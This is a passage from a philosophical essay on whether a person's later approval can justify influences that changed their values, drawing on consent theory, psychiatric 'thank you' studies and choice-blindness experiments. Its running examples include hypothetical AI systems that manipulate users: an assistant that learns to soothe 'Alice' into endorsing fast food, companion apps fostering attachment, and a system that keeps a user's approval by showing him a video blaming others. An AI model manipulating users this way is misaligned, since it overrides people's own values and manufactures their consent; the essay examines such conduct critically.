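The logic seems right, but in practice a surgeon who doubts a consent form can ask the patient now, and can't yet ask what the patient will think next year. Chwang accepts that later consent may be harder to predict, but says this only means that the prediction needs stronger grounds. He thinks the grounds are sometimes strong enough, as in John Stuart Mill's example of a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge when there is no time to warn him. An officer may seize the man, who will presumably not object once he learns that the bridge is unsafe.

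The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* casts doubt on whether later consent justifies the officer. If the man condemns him for interfering, the officer was still right to seize him, provided he didn't know the man would object. The protest only makes it wrong to seize him again. If so, the officer seems to be relying on the likelihood that the man has not understood the danger. That excuse lasts only for the few seconds before the officer can ask him, whereas an AI system that influences a user over several months has plenty of time to ask.

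Kasachkoff raised another problem, which is that a person might be grateful for an interference after one year and regret it after five, and it is unclear which opinion should count. Chwang answers that people also change their minds beforehand. Counting only their last opinion before the act may not help, he points out, because it could be a drunken "yes" that follows a sober "no". Besides, a defender of later consent could similarly count only the first opinion after the act.

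The two proposals are not equally good for changes in values. A person's last opinion before an influence begins is at least free of that influence, while their first opinion afterwards is the most exposed to it, and possibly to effects that will soon vanish, like the shift that Rahman and colleagues measured. It is better to wait, but there is no natural date at which to stop. Although wavering beforehand has to end when the act takes place, a person can keep changing their mind afterwards for the rest of their life.

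Parity is least convincing in cases of mind control. If a scientist brainwashes people into consenting afterwards to what he did to them, their consent is worthless. Chwang points out that a scientist could also brainwash people into consenting beforehand, and nobody concludes from this that prior consent is worthless in general. He thinks the opinion a person held before the brainwashing should outweigh the one they held after it. Children are a harder case because, whether they grow up in a cult or an ordinary family, they never had an earlier opinion to override. For them, he says, we must ask whether their consent came about through their rational faculties or bypassed them. He leaves others to work out exactly which causes are acceptable.

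In his examples, though, the interference is usually separate from anything that would corrupt the person's verdict on it. An officer who pulls a man off a bridge doesn't alter the man's ability to judge the officer. Corrupting a patient's prior consent to an operation takes an extra act, which others can look for. But a change of values always alters the person who will judge it, so the change itself may have corrupted any later consent. And once the decision depends on whether the person came to approve through reasoning, the approval no longer decides much on its own.

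Chwang also considers a man who forces sex on women, confident that they won't mind afterwards. His main reply is that in sexual matters a refusal outweighs consent given at another time. The same rule explains why a woman who agreed yesterday can refuse today, so the example doesn't count against later consent in particular. He contrasts sex with an agreement to sell a collection of Beatles albums, where changing one's mind deserves less protection.

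How much later approval counts then depends largely on whether a person's values are more like their body or their record collection. If they are like the body, nothing Diana says in April can excuse the trainer, because she refused in January. Later approval would matter only for people who never refused, such as small children and those who drifted into attachments to chatbots. Neither Sun nor Chwang settles which comparison is right, since Sun's argument about irrevocable consent covers only the body and Chwang takes no position on why sex is special.

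### "I'll be glad I did it"

In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, Harman (2009) argues that a person's predicted later approval is often not a good guide to what to do, even when nobody has warped anyone's preferences, the later self is thinking clearly, and its approval is easy to predict.

Her example of success is an everyday choice between working on a paper and going to the cinema one evening. She realises that if she works, she will be glad tomorrow that she did, and concludes that she should work. This looks like perfectly good reasoning. By "glad" she means preferring what happened to what would have happened otherwise, not feeling happy.

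In her example of failure, parents are deciding whether their deaf baby should have a cochlear implant, a device that would let him hear well enough to understand speech. They have deaf friends whose characters and friendships have been strongly shaped by deafness, and who don't wish they had been cured. The parents predict that if they decline the implant, their son will become like these friends, they will love him as he is, and they will be glad of their choice. They conclude that they should decline.

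Both arguments infer what someone should choose now from what they will prefer later. Harman suggests that the arguments rely on a principle she calls *Reflection for Desires*. According to this principle, a person should prefer something now if she reasonably expects that she will later prefer it, that this later preference will be reasonable, and that she won't by then be in a worse position to know the facts or evaluate them. If she should prefer to make a certain choice, it seems to follow that she should make it.

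This principle is modelled on a rule about beliefs. In its simplest form, the rule is that people should believe now what they expect to believe later. If a woman knows that tomorrow's blood test will leave her confident that she is anaemic, she may as well be confident today. This form fails when something other than evidence will cause the belief. If she knows that a drug will convince her tomorrow that she is descended from Napoleon, she should not believe it today. Harman's version therefore requires that the later belief be reasonable and that the person not be in a worse position to judge then. Some philosophers accept the rule with those conditions because it amounts to treating one's future self as an expert.

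Harman excludes similar cases for desires. If a drug would lead someone to make terrible choices and be delighted with them, she would be glad she took it, but only because it had warped her perceptions, so her gladness is no reason to take it. The parents' perceptions are not warped, and they are right about how their son's life will go. Harman thinks it would be entirely reasonable for them to be glad, but she still thinks their argument fails.

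Her explanation is that beliefs have a fixed target. Whether a woman is anaemic doesn't depend on whom she loves, so her present and future selves are trying to get the same answer right. But what it is reasonable to prefer can change with people's attachments and characters. The parents of a deaf man of twenty love that particular man, and they can reasonably prefer the past that made him, even while admitting that an implant would have been better for everyone. The parents of a baby don't yet have that man to love, so a preference that will be reasonable for them in twenty years is not reasonable today.

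The paper is different because the fact that things will go better if she works on it explains both why she should and why she will be glad she did. Her gladness is a sign that the choice was good, but it doesn't make the choice good.

Some people will reject the example because Harman assumes that it is worse to be deaf than to hear. Many deaf people deny this, and Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, also declines to accept it. But Harman's objection to the principle requires only that the parents are not obliged to prefer leaving the baby deaf. She also gives the example of a fourteen-year-old girl who is thinking of having a baby. The girl can predict that she would love the child and never wish it away, yet it would be better for her to wait.

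If the girl waits, she will probably have a different child in her twenties and be glad she did. Reasoning from future gladness therefore supports both having a baby now and waiting. Harman argues that even though the girl will be happy either way, it would be unreasonable not to wait, because her life would go so much better if she did. Harman thinks an ordinary fourteen-year-old can see this.

The girl also can't break the tie by asking which choice would leave her more glad. Harman describes Mary, who can barely support her four children. A fifth child would leave the whole family considerably worse off, but Mary would love it intensely, while sensibly deciding not to have it would give her only mild satisfaction. She would therefore be more glad after making the worse decision. Alice's developers used much the same measure when they trained her assistant.

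Harman does not dismiss the reasoning altogether. In her view, the fact that one will be glad of an action is normally a good reason to think that one should do it, but other facts can defeat this reason. She gives a partial list of four:

1. The gladness would be unreasonable.
2. The gladness would be due to misleading evidence.
3. The gladness would arise out of love for and attachment to someone.
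4. The gladness would arise because the person could not identify with who they would otherwise have been.

A person reasons badly if she relies on the prediction despite knowing that one of these is true, but if she doesn't know, she has reasoned well and been unlucky.

Most people who distrust final Alice have the first two in mind. If the assistant soothed her with false claims about fast food, her contentment is due to misleading evidence. The other two are more disturbing because they can be present even when everyone has been honest. A man who has grown attached to an AI companion may be as sincerely glad he installed the app as a mother is that she had her child. Harman was writing about love between people, but if the comparison holds, the man's gladness tells us little about whether he should have installed the app, and even less about whether anyone else should.

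Harman's clearest case of a change in values is a person who is thinking of joining the Army Reserves in peacetime. He doesn't mind being what others call lazy, and he likes his habit of challenging authority. He knows that the army would make him tougher and more respectful, and that he would come to value these traits. Harman admits that "I'll be glad I did it" sounds convincing here, but she thinks it fails as it does for the deaf child's parents. The soldier would approve of the change by standards he acquired through it.

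The fourth item on the list seems to cover most deep changes of value. Someone who has taken up gardening can easily picture themselves without it, and their approval is fairly good evidence that taking it up was worthwhile. Someone whose faith, friends and ambitions have all changed will find it hard to relate to the person they would otherwise have become, and may recoil from that life because it is no longer theirs. Later approval is therefore least informative about the largest changes, which are also the hardest to imagine beforehand.

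### Asking psychiatric patients again

Psychiatrists have used something like the later-self test for decades to defend admitting people to hospital against their will. They argue that many patients object at first but change their minds after treatment, and may even be grateful that clinicians overrode them. The psychiatrist Alan Stone called this the "thank you" theory. It is a version of Dworkin's wager with a doctor in place of the parent, and researchers can check how often patients later approve.

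Beck and Golowka (1988), in *A study of enforced treatment in relation to Stone's "thank you" theory*, asked 104 patients in a state hospital what they thought of their hospitalisation and treatment, and interviewed 60 of them again at discharge. Nearly two-thirds of these 60 were involuntary patients who had initially doubted that hospital would help them. By discharge, 15 of these doubters, roughly four in ten, had come to see it as helpful.

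Even this figure is uncertain, because 44 of the original 104 patients had no second interview. Suppose about two-thirds of those 44 were also involuntary doubters. The true share of converts would then be about 22% if none of those doubters changed their minds and about 65% if all of them did. People who leave angry may be less willing to talk to researchers, which would make the lower end more likely, but the data aren't enough to confirm this.

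Patients can also see hospital as helpful without being thankful for having been forced into it. *Patients' Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization* followed patients from admission to a later interview and treated these questions separately. Some patients came to believe that they had needed to be in hospital, but their sense of having been coerced did not fade, and attitudes to hospitalisation did not become more positive. Patients who had experienced coercion did not appear grateful, even when they had concluded that they needed the treatment. This counts directly against the "thank you" theory, or at least against the gratitude its name implies. It also shows that real patients distinguish between approving of a result and approving of the act that caused it.

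Katsakou, Rose and colleagues (2012) interviewed involuntary patients from 22 hospitals in England for *Psychiatric patients' views on why their involuntary hospitalisation was right or wrong*. Most said they had felt mentally unwell before admission and out of control during treatment. Some still thought the admission was right. They said it had prevented further harm and given them a safe place to recover, and that coercion had been necessary because they couldn't recognise at the time that they needed help. Others thought it was wrong because they believed less coercive care could have dealt with their problems, and some were ambivalent.

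*Impact of coercive measures on life stories* (2011), based on interviews with 15 people, found a similar range of views. Some looked back on their admission as a "necessary emergency brake" and others as an "unnecessary overreaction". Studies of this kind can't show how common each view is, but they show that the people who disagreed had often had similar experiences.

More recent research has not filled the gap. Iudici, Girolimetto and colleagues reviewed the literature in *Implications of Involuntary Psychiatric Admission* and noted that only a few studies have focused strictly on the outcomes of involuntary admission. These studies don't support the claim that patients usually end up thankful, or the claim that they hardly ever do.

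Even a much higher rate of gratitude would be hard to interpret. Suppose a man refuses admission, is treated for six weeks, and then says the doctors were right. He may have recovered the judgement he had before he fell ill. He may have accepted the staff's account because he heard it every day. Or he may want to go home and know which answer sounds healthy. He would give the same reply at a discharge interview in all three cases.

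Comparing his answer with what he thought before the illness is one way to separate the first explanation from the others. Jessica's self-binding document recorded what she thought earlier, and her agreement with it after she recovered suggests that she had returned to her own view. Few patients have such a record, and without one a researcher can't easily tell a restored judgement from a new one.

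Another approach is to test whether patients who understand their illness better are more likely to approve. *A mixed methods study examining perceptions by service-users of their involuntary admission* (2021) compared the clinical insight of 42 people with what they said three months after their involuntary status had ended. Earlier interview studies had linked poor insight to negative attitudes. This link seems to support the "thank you" theory, because the patients who see their situation most clearly would be the ones who approve, but it would be partly built into the measure if insight is defined as clinicians commonly understand it. They take it to include accepting that one is ill and needs treatment, so someone who denies that he needed treatment would count as lacking insight partly because he disagrees with the doctors.

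A patient also cannot compare his life with the one he would have had without the admission. He may be glad he went to hospital because he got better, but he might also have got better at home with daily visits from a nurse, and been glad of that instead. Harman's fourteen-year-old is in the same position, since she will be glad whichever way she chooses. The patients in England who objected to their admission often had this comparison in mind, because they thought gentler care would have been enough.

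Psychiatry should suit the later-self test well. The illness is often temporary, the treatment aims to restore the person's judgement, and the later self may well share the values of the self before the episode. None of this holds for Alice. Researchers can also interview patients months after they leave hospital, when nobody is treating them, but a user who has come to approve of how an assistant changed her values is probably still talking to it every day.

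## Approval that the influence itself produces

A user who approves of how an assistant changed her values may have found that the new values suit her. But the assistant may have supplied the approval along with the values, and then her "yes" shows only that the influence worked. *Self-validating manipulation* is influence that meets three conditions:

1. The person rejects the change beforehand.
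2. The person approves of it afterwards.
3. The person has no ground for approving that is independent of the influence.

Most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as "independent". Suppose Diana's trainer nudged her into running against her wishes, and in April she says she approves. She might explain that she sleeps better and can keep up with her nephews. She already wanted both in January, so she has an independent ground for approving, even though she would never have started running without the nudges. But she might say only that fitness matters to her. That answer gives no independent ground, because the trainer made fitness matter to her, so her case meets all three conditions.

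The definition doesn't require anyone to have planned the approval. Nobody set out to make Alice endorse fast food, but her assistant learned to soothe her, and she came to endorse fast food as a result.

### Lying, coercion and education

A lie works by giving someone a false belief, so approval that rests on a lie should disappear when the person learns the truth. If the trainer invented a warning about Diana's heart, a cardiologist could tell her it was false. But if the trainer told her nothing false and she simply came to care about fitness, she has no false belief to correct. A lie can also start someone on a habit that she later values for itself, and her approval might then survive the discovery of the lie.

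Coercion makes people comply through force or threats, and it need not change what they think of it. Some psychiatric patients who concluded that they had needed to be in hospital still felt that clinicians had coerced them. Self-validating manipulation may also begin with force, but the person ends up agreeing with whoever used the force.

Education is harder to separate, because teachers also instil the standards their pupils later use to judge the teaching. Chwang credits Haley Richmond with pointing out that this is true of nearly all successful child rearing.

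One difference is that a child often has no earlier view of the value in question. A nine-year-old who hates practising scales is rejecting the practice, and has probably never considered whether to love Schubert. Another is that good teaching gives pupils the means to criticise what they are taught. A girl who learns in history lessons to ask who wrote a document, and why, can ask the same about her textbook. A school that punishes such questions is closer to manipulating its pupils.

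### Rawls's converts

The political philosopher John Rawls imagined two people of sound mind who hold different religious or philosophical beliefs. Somebody subjects both of them, against their wishes, to a psychological process that converts each to the other's view. In time, both sincerely accept their new beliefs, and nobody can fault either outlook as irrational. Rawls held that imposing the process is still wrong.

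Rawls raises the case in his discussion of paternalism. He thought that anyone who overrides people for their own good must be able to argue that they will accept the decision once their reason has developed or recovered. The case of the converts shows that such acceptance isn't enough. He therefore also required that the person's reason or will has evidently failed or is absent, and that the intervention respects justice and follows what others know of the person's more lasting aims. The converts' reason had not failed, so nobody was entitled to intervene.

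He justifies this with a thought experiment in which people choose the principles of their society without knowing who they will be in it or what they will believe. Someone choosing this way would want her convictions protected, whatever they turn out to be. A rule that permitted conversion whenever the convert ended up content would not protect those convictions. Rawls held that methods of education must respect the same limits.

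The two people also swap beliefs. The second convert started with the belief that the first acquires, and he had whatever reasons support it, yet the process removed his belief just as easily. If the two beliefs contradict each other, at least one convert now approves of having acquired a false belief. Because the process produces approval in both directions, we can't use that approval to judge which conversion, if either, was an improvement.

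### Do piano lessons validate themselves?

Howard retells the story with a psychiatrist who is considering shock therapy to change a patient's philosophical belief. If we ask him why the treatment is permissible, he says she will be glad of it. If we then ask why she will be glad, he can only say "because I administered the treatment". His answer gives the cause of her gladness but no justification. Howard calls this a bad form of bootstrapping.

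Even so, Howard thinks Rawls dismisses later approval too quickly. All our values have causes, including our circumstances, relationships and bodies, so we can't reject someone's approval just because another person's action led to it. For example, parents make a child take piano lessons, and the lessons help produce the taste for music that makes the adult grateful for them. If that influence discredited the adult's gratitude, it would also discredit gratitude for most of a normal upbringing.

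For Howard, the weight of the patient's approval depends on how the treatment produces it. If the psychiatrist simply implants the approval, it does little to justify what he did. But if the patient develops new values over time and can offer an independent justification for them, her approval can carry some weight, even though the treatment caused her to have those values.

This answers the objection about causes, but Rawls's own argument was about protecting people of sound mind from having others replace their convictions. Howard sets aside the lack of consent because parents inevitably shape their children without it. That reason doesn't apply to adults, who can be asked. Being able to justify a belief also doesn't show that nobody implanted it. Rawls's converts could probably defend their new faiths at length, just as they could defend their old ones a year earlier.

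The piano lessons may differ from the conversion in that the person could have come to disapprove of them. Neither having a cause nor being able to argue for the approval distinguishes the two cases. Adults who had piano lessons can call them a waste of time, and some do. The lessons taught them what playing is like but left them to judge its worth, whereas Rawls's process also determines the judgment. On this reading, a ground for approval is independent only if the influence left the person able to find it lacking.

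### The clown's broken legs

Howard also discusses a supposedly true story from the journalist A. J. Liebling. An old man from the Fratellini family of clowns explained on French television why there were so few good young circus clowns. When he was a child, he said, his father, "bless him", had broken his legs so that he would walk comically, and nowadays some people would take a poor view of that.

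The father could have predicted this gratitude. Howard imagines him reasoning that clowning is the best profession, that a proper clown needs the walk, and that he is glad his own father broke his legs. His prediction comes true, yet it seems obvious that he had no right to break the boy's legs. It is harder to explain why in terms the family might accept, since they would deny that a clown's life is worse than any other.

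Howard's explanation uses Jon Elster's notion of an *adaptive preference*. When people lose options, they may come, without noticing, to prefer something they can still have to the things they can't. The usual illustration is the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Some philosophers define adaptive preferences by the oppressive conditions in which they form, or by whether people settle for something inferior. Elster defines them only by how they form, so Howard can use the notion against the father without claiming that walking comically is worse.

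The father has to admit that broken legs will close off many possible lives, because he means to trade those lives for excellence at clowning. He therefore also has to admit that his son might become glad as a way of coping with an injury he can't undo. Beforehand, the father can't distinguish that kind of gladness from a genuine love of clowning. Coming to terms with the injury wouldn't justify inflicting it, so the father can't appeal to the gladness he predicts. This holds even if the son would in fact have loved clowning for its own sake.

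A more direct objection to the father comes from the philosopher Joel Feinberg. *Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001) describes his view that adults hold certain rights in trust for a child until the child is old enough to use them. His example is that cutting off a child's legs violates the child's right to walk in the future. On that view, the father wrongs the boy as soon as he breaks the boy's legs, whatever the old man later says on television. Howard's argument still helps explain why the old man's gratitude is a poor defence.

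But the argument needs a limit, since almost every influence closes off some options. A child who spends Wednesday afternoons at the piano can't spend them playing football. Howard requires that the options shrink significantly. Deciding what is significant means judging which options matter, so the definition has to rank ways of life to some degree, although it was supposed to avoid doing so.

Adaptive preferences can also form without manipulation. If the only factory in a town closes, people there may stop wanting the careers it offered, though nobody tried to change their minds. Conversely, Rawls's process changes beliefs without removing any options. Still, removing options is one way to produce approval. The user of the companion app who no longer has free evenings may say he prefers it that way, but perhaps his friends have stopped inviting him. Unlike the clown, he could find out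 whether he really does prefer it if they started inviting him again.

### Asking what the person would have regretted

Howard thinks the psychiatrist and the clown's father make the same mistake. They consider how the person will feel if they act, and ignore how the person would have felt if they hadn't. The mistake is possible even when nobody's values change. Someone who spends the evening working on a paper will be glad of the progress, but she would have been just as glad if she had caught up with an old friend instead, so she can't use her gladness to choose between them. Harman's choice between the paper and the cinema seems easier only because we assume that she would have regretted seeing the film.

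For Harman, predicted gladness is normally a good reason to act unless something defeats it. Howard instead puts the burden on the person who appeals to it, and proposes a principle with two requirements for acting on someone else's behalf:

1. One can reasonably predict that the other person will reasonably be glad of the act.
2. One can reasonably suppose that the other person would reasonably have regretted it if one had not acted.

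Regretting something, in this sense, means preferring that things had gone differently. The principle doesn't involve comparing how glad the person would be in each case, because the act itself may change the values that determine how glad they are.

Piano lessons can meet both requirements. Some people who had lessons are glad of them, and some who never had them wish their parents had insisted. The second group's opinion is useful evidence because lessons had no chance to shape it. But they have to be asked whether they wish they had practised scales for ten years, since they may wish only that they could play. Forced conversion gets no such support from believers whom nobody converted, because they are glad that people left them alone.

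The principle doesn't support Diana's trainer either, if she would have spent the spring on the couch and felt she had missed nothing. It would support the trainer if she would have ended up with a bad back, wishing somebody had pushed her. If Alice's assistant had kept urging her to eat well, she would presumably have been glad of that too. Manipulating a person can make them approve of the change afterwards, but it can't make the person they would have been without it regret being left alone.

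That makes the principle demanding. The man who despises his foreign neighbours would feel no regret if he never changed, so the principle doesn't support changing him. But it doesn't forbid changing him either. Howard treats future attitudes as only one source of justification, and the man's neighbours may have other justifications for changing him.

Howard concedes in a footnote that the principle doesn't fit the clown case, since the father has no reason to expect regret from either choice. Whether or not he breaks the boy's legs, the boy will be glad of the choice. But only the gladness about the broken legs might be adaptive, so Howard adds that, other things being equal, the father should choose the course where he can trust the boy's approval.

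### When either choice would win approval

Cochlear implants are a harder case. Surgeons generally get the best results when a child is under three, so parents usually have to decide. Howard sets aside whether it is worse to be deaf than to hear and asks only what the child, Stevie, would think later. Whether his mother agrees to the implant or declines it, he will probably grow up glad of her choice, and reasonably so. Since neither choice is likely to lead to regret, the principle doesn't show which one she should make.

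Howard thinks Stevie's mother can reasonably reject an attempt to break the tie as in the clown's case by arguing that deafness would reduce Stevie's options and make his gladness suspect. He says she may believe that a child whose first language is sign language can pursue the same variety of worthwhile lives as a hearing child, and that many of the obstacles come from how other people treat deafness. The Fratellini father can't say anything similar, because he wants to narrow his son's options.

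Howard calls this account "too simple a gloss", and many people will find it too optimistic. Someone who believes that deafness itself closes off many good lives will distrust Stevie's gladness for the same reason they distrust the clown's. Whether we can rely on his approval then depends on whether deafness is a loss, the question we hoped his approval would help answer.

Stevie's mother can still choose wrongly despite the tie. Howard notes that some advocates for deaf infants accept that Stevie would be glad either way, yet believe that early implants harm a child's welfare. A tie can also arise because a person would regret either choice. Howard's example is Milo, the boy in *The Phantom Tollbooth* who wants to be out of school when he is in it and in school when he is out. He too must decide on other grounds.

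Howard suggests that parents who can't imagine their child's experience can still learn from people who have lived through something similar. But if people with implants and people without them all say they are glad, their answers don't help the parents decide, no matter how many people the parents ask.

### An illustration with numbers

The same thing can happen with much smaller influences. *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* (Hausman, 2022) discusses employers who enrol their staff in a retirement plan unless they opt out. Many employees have no fixed preference about such plans and form one when they have to choose, so the default influences what they prefer. They might be equally satisfied whichever way the employer steered them. If so, their satisfaction doesn't show that enrolment made them better off.

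To see how much we can learn from approval, consider an invented example. An app steers 100 people towards way of life A and 100 similar people towards way of life B. One of the two is better for people like them, but we don't know which. Afterwards, 90 people in each group approve.

The *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly a piece of evidence supports a claim. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Here the claim is that A is better, and the evidence is that someone whom the app steered to A approves. Since both groups approve at the same rate, people are as likely to approve of the worse life as of the better one:

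likelihood ratio = 0.90 / 0.90 = 1

To update our opinion, we multiply the odds we gave the claim beforehand by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. If we thought there was a 50% chance that A was better, we should still think the chance is 50% after hearing that 90% of the people in group A approve.

Now suppose that people can tell the difference to some extent. From similar choices where the better option was already clear, we know that 90 in 100 approve of being steered to the better one and only 30 in 100 approve of being steered to the worse one:

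likelihood ratio = 0.90 / 0.30 = 3

If the odds that A is better start even, one person's approval of A raises them to 3:1, a 75% chance. But if we had good reasons to give A only a 20% chance, the approval raises the odds from 1:4 to 3:4, or about a 43% chance. We should still think that A is probably worse.

The ratio can be the same whether both rates are high or low. If 30 in 100 approved of the better option and 10 in 100 approved of the worse, the ratio would again be 3. An app whose users rarely approve of its influence could therefore provide better evidence than one whose users nearly always do.

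Disapproval can be more informative than approval. With approval rates of 90% and 30%, 10 in 100 people disapprove of the better option and 70 in 100 disapprove of the worse one. The likelihood ratio for a complaint is therefore 1/7, so a single complaint lowers the probability that A is better from 50% to 12.5%.

Approvals from two satisfied users give a ratio of 9, or 3 times 3, only if they are independent given which option is better. If the same app has praised a thousand people for choosing A, their approvals may largely reflect the praise, so we should not multiply by 3 for each of them.

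The larger problem is finding the ratio. To get a figure such as 3, we need cases where we know, without relying on approval, which option was better. For nudges, Hausman relies on generalisations, for example that fruit is a healthier dessert than chocolate mousse and that it is good to be healthier. He thinks these can justify displaying the fruit more prominently in a cafeteria, since anyone who wants the mousse can still take it. But we have no comparably uncontroversial generalisation about whether a devout life is better than a secular one. Even if we had one that showed the new values were better, it wouldn't show that anyone was entitled to bring them about.

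### Where the definition is unclear

The likelihood ratio comes in degrees, but the definition depends only on whether the person has any independent ground for approval. Final Alice is glad that she no longer frets about her health, and this ground is independent of the assistant's influence because initial Alice also disliked fretting. The assistant therefore passes under a strict reading of the definition, even though initial Alice would hardly have given up her health to stop worrying.

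One could amend it by asking whether the independent grounds would justify her approval on their own. Relief from worry probably wouldn't be enough by initial Alice's standards, because she cared more about staying well, but it might be by final Alice's. The assistant also changed how much each thing matters to her, so the amendment needs a further argument about whose weighting to use.

It is also unclear how to treat reasons that a person can learn only through the change. The woman who became devout may say she has learned something about gratitude through prayer that she couldn't have understood before. The influence gave her this reason, but perhaps only in the way that a first trip to the mountains gives someone a reason to go back. Dismissing her reason because she lacked it beforehand would rule out learning from experience.

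Yet Bob also says that he has learned something. Other people can sometimes check such a claim. If a pianist says that lessons trained her ear, she can point out wrong notes that others miss, and a recording will confirm them. Others can also investigate the claims about the world in Bob's theories. It is much harder to check what the devout woman has learned about gratitude, because the people best placed to confirm it may be those who have gone through the same change.

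People also can't explain why they hold many of their ordinary values. *Liberalism and Paternalism* (2009) stresses how often people hold relatively unreflective convictions. A man may value punctuality without being able to say why, even though nobody manipulated him into it. The definition doesn't cover him, because he never rejected punctuality. But for the same reason, it doesn't cover people who gradually fell in love with a chatbot without having considered the idea, even if the chatbot produced their approval as thoroughly as Rawls's process would have.

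*Liberalism and Paternalism* also criticises the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (not Gerald Dworkin, who wrote about future-oriented consent) for making concessions to paternalistic acts that people come to endorse, and then placing arbitrary limits on that endorsement. Requiring an independent ground is open to the same charge, because someone who accepts Diana's approval on the ground that fitness is good, and rejects Bob's on the ground that conspiracy theories are bad, is really judging their new values.

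To avoid this, one would have to ask in both cases whether the influence would have produced approval even if the change had been bad for the person. Diana might well have turned against the trainer if running had ruined her knees, but if Bob had lost his job because of his theories, the system could have kept his approval by showing him a video that blamed someone else.

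## What people say about attitudes they were led into

To test whether people would approve of an influence regardless of its merits, researchers can lead them to an arbitrary view and see whether they accept it. Psychologists do something like this by showing people altered versions of their own answers. Many people don't object, and some explain at length why they hold an opinion they rejected minutes earlier. Researchers call this *choice blindness*.

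The alteration reverses the person's answer, so two people who disagree may each end up defending the other's original answer, like Rawls's two converts.

### Defending the other face

In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) showed 40 people, mostly students, pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. In three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked why the participant preferred it. Participants noticed about a third of these swaps, even counting those who mentioned only at the end that something had seemed strange. When they saw the same pairs again later in the session, they chose the face they had originally chosen in 93% of the ordinary pairs, but in only 57% of the swapped ones.

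A taste in faces is not a value, and the new preference may not last. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* found a similar shift among participants in Singapore that lasted for minutes but not for days or weeks. However, Sivén, Strandberg and colleagues (2016) point out in *Lasting Political Attitude Change Induced by False Feedback About Own Survey Responses* that these participants had learned about the swaps before they chose again. The new preference may have faded by itself or disappeared because people found out where it came from. The difference matters for the later-self test because approval that depends on not knowing about the influence is worth much less than approval that persists after the person learns of it.

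### Political opinions a week later

Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, kept the trick secret for longer. In two experiments at Lund University in Sweden, participants (140 in one, 232 in the other) marked on a tablet how far they agreed with 12 political statements. An experimenter then went over four of the answers with them. The tablet had moved two of these to the other side of the scale, so someone who opposed putting the state back in charge of elementary schools might find her mark on the side supporting it. Half the participants only had to confirm each answer, and the other half also had to give reasons for it. Anyone could correct an answer by pressing a button.

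Participants corrected about half of the altered answers and accepted the rest as their own. They rated the same statements again on paper a few minutes later, and once more after about a week. Strandberg and colleagues' combined estimates for the answers that people had accepted imply the following shifts towards the false answer, on a 100-point scale:

| What participants did with the false answer | Minutes later | A week later |
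|---|---|---|
| Only confirmed it | about 20 points | about 10 points |
| Also gave reasons for it | about 30 points | about 20 points |

A week later, 41% of the accepted answers in the first experiment and 47% in the second were still on the opposite side of the scale from the person's original answer. For answers that nobody had altered, the figures were 12% and 17%.

These figures probably overstate how easily the trick changes minds. People chose which altered answers to correct, and they had been less confident about the ones they let stand. It is fairer to compare all the altered answers with all the unaltered ones, because the researchers chose at random which answers to alter. On that comparison, the shift in the first experiment was about 13 points after a few minutes and 5 after a week. In the second it was about 12 and then 7.

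The effect of giving reasons is also less certain than it first appears, because it was clear only among the answers that people accepted. Participants who had to give reasons corrected slightly more of the alterations, so the answers they let through may have been the ones on which they were easiest to persuade. Among participants who accepted a false answer, talking about it for longer made no clear difference.

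Still, defending a view plausibly makes people hold it more firmly. If so, asking people to justify their approval could help produce that approval. For example, if Alice's assistant asks her every Friday what she enjoys about her new diet, her answers could gradually make her surer that she approves of it.

Strandberg and colleagues' participants endorsed their new opinions without knowing that a trick had changed them, so they couldn't have approved of the change. The researchers explained the trick only after the last rating, and they do not report whether anyone wanted to keep the new opinion. But the experiments show that it isn't enough to ask people afterward what they would have said before, because someone who can't remember the answer she gave five minutes ago may sincerely say that she has always thought this way.

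### From opinions to votes

A person can change her mind about petrol taxes without changing anything she cares about deeply. Hall, Strandberg and colleagues tested whether several small alterations could affect a larger commitment in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (2013). Near the end of Sweden's 2010 election campaign, they asked people how they meant to vote and gave them 12 statements on which the left-wing and right-wing coalitions disagreed. For 113 participants, the experimenter secretly filled in a second form favouring the opposing side and stuck it over the original answers.

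Participants corrected only 22% of the altered answers that the experimenter asked them to explain. The experimenter then added up the answers, and 92% of participants accepted a total that put them in the opposing camp. When they stated their voting intention again, it had moved by an average of 16 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 2 points among 47 people whose answers were not altered.

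Hall and colleagues' best-known figure is the 48% of participants who were willing to consider switching coalitions. But this includes the 12% of participants who were undecided both before and after. Another 10% went from firmly supporting one side to firmly supporting the other, and 19% went from supporting a side to being undecided.

Hall and colleagues revealed the trick straight away and asked people how they felt. Some of those whose voting intention had not changed were relieved, and one said "pheeew… I'm not a social democrat after all!" Their relief is a kind of verdict after disclosure, but these people had resisted the influence. The researchers do not report how many people reacted this way, and they did not measure voting intentions again.

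The effect on votes did not appear in Argentina. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017), trained magicians repeated the experiment with 56 people in Buenos Aires shortly before the 2015 presidential election. Participants noticed only 40% of the altered answers they had to justify, yet nobody who had a preferred candidate switched. In an online version that 3,106 people completed, 5% of those with altered answers changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance.

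The online version was a weaker test because it moved answers only just past the midpoint and told people an algorithm had matched them with the other candidate. But the street version was close to the Swedish one. Participants on the street mainly said they felt too strongly to vote for the other party, or that the questions had missed what they cared about. The Argentine result suggests that people may readily defend a false answer on a particular policy without giving up the loyalty behind their vote. Similarly, *Depolarizing American voters* claims only that false feedback made people see themselves as more open to competing candidates "at least momentarily".

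### People who notice and say nothing

People may accept even single swapped answers less often than they appear to. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, suspected that many people notice the swaps but keep quiet. They showed 41 participants pairs of colour photographs on a computer and swapped the chosen picture eight times. Participants reported 56% of the swaps. After the researchers explained the trick, participants correctly identified 83% of the swaps they had not reported. Their pupils had also widened, a common sign of surprise, at both reported and unreported swaps.

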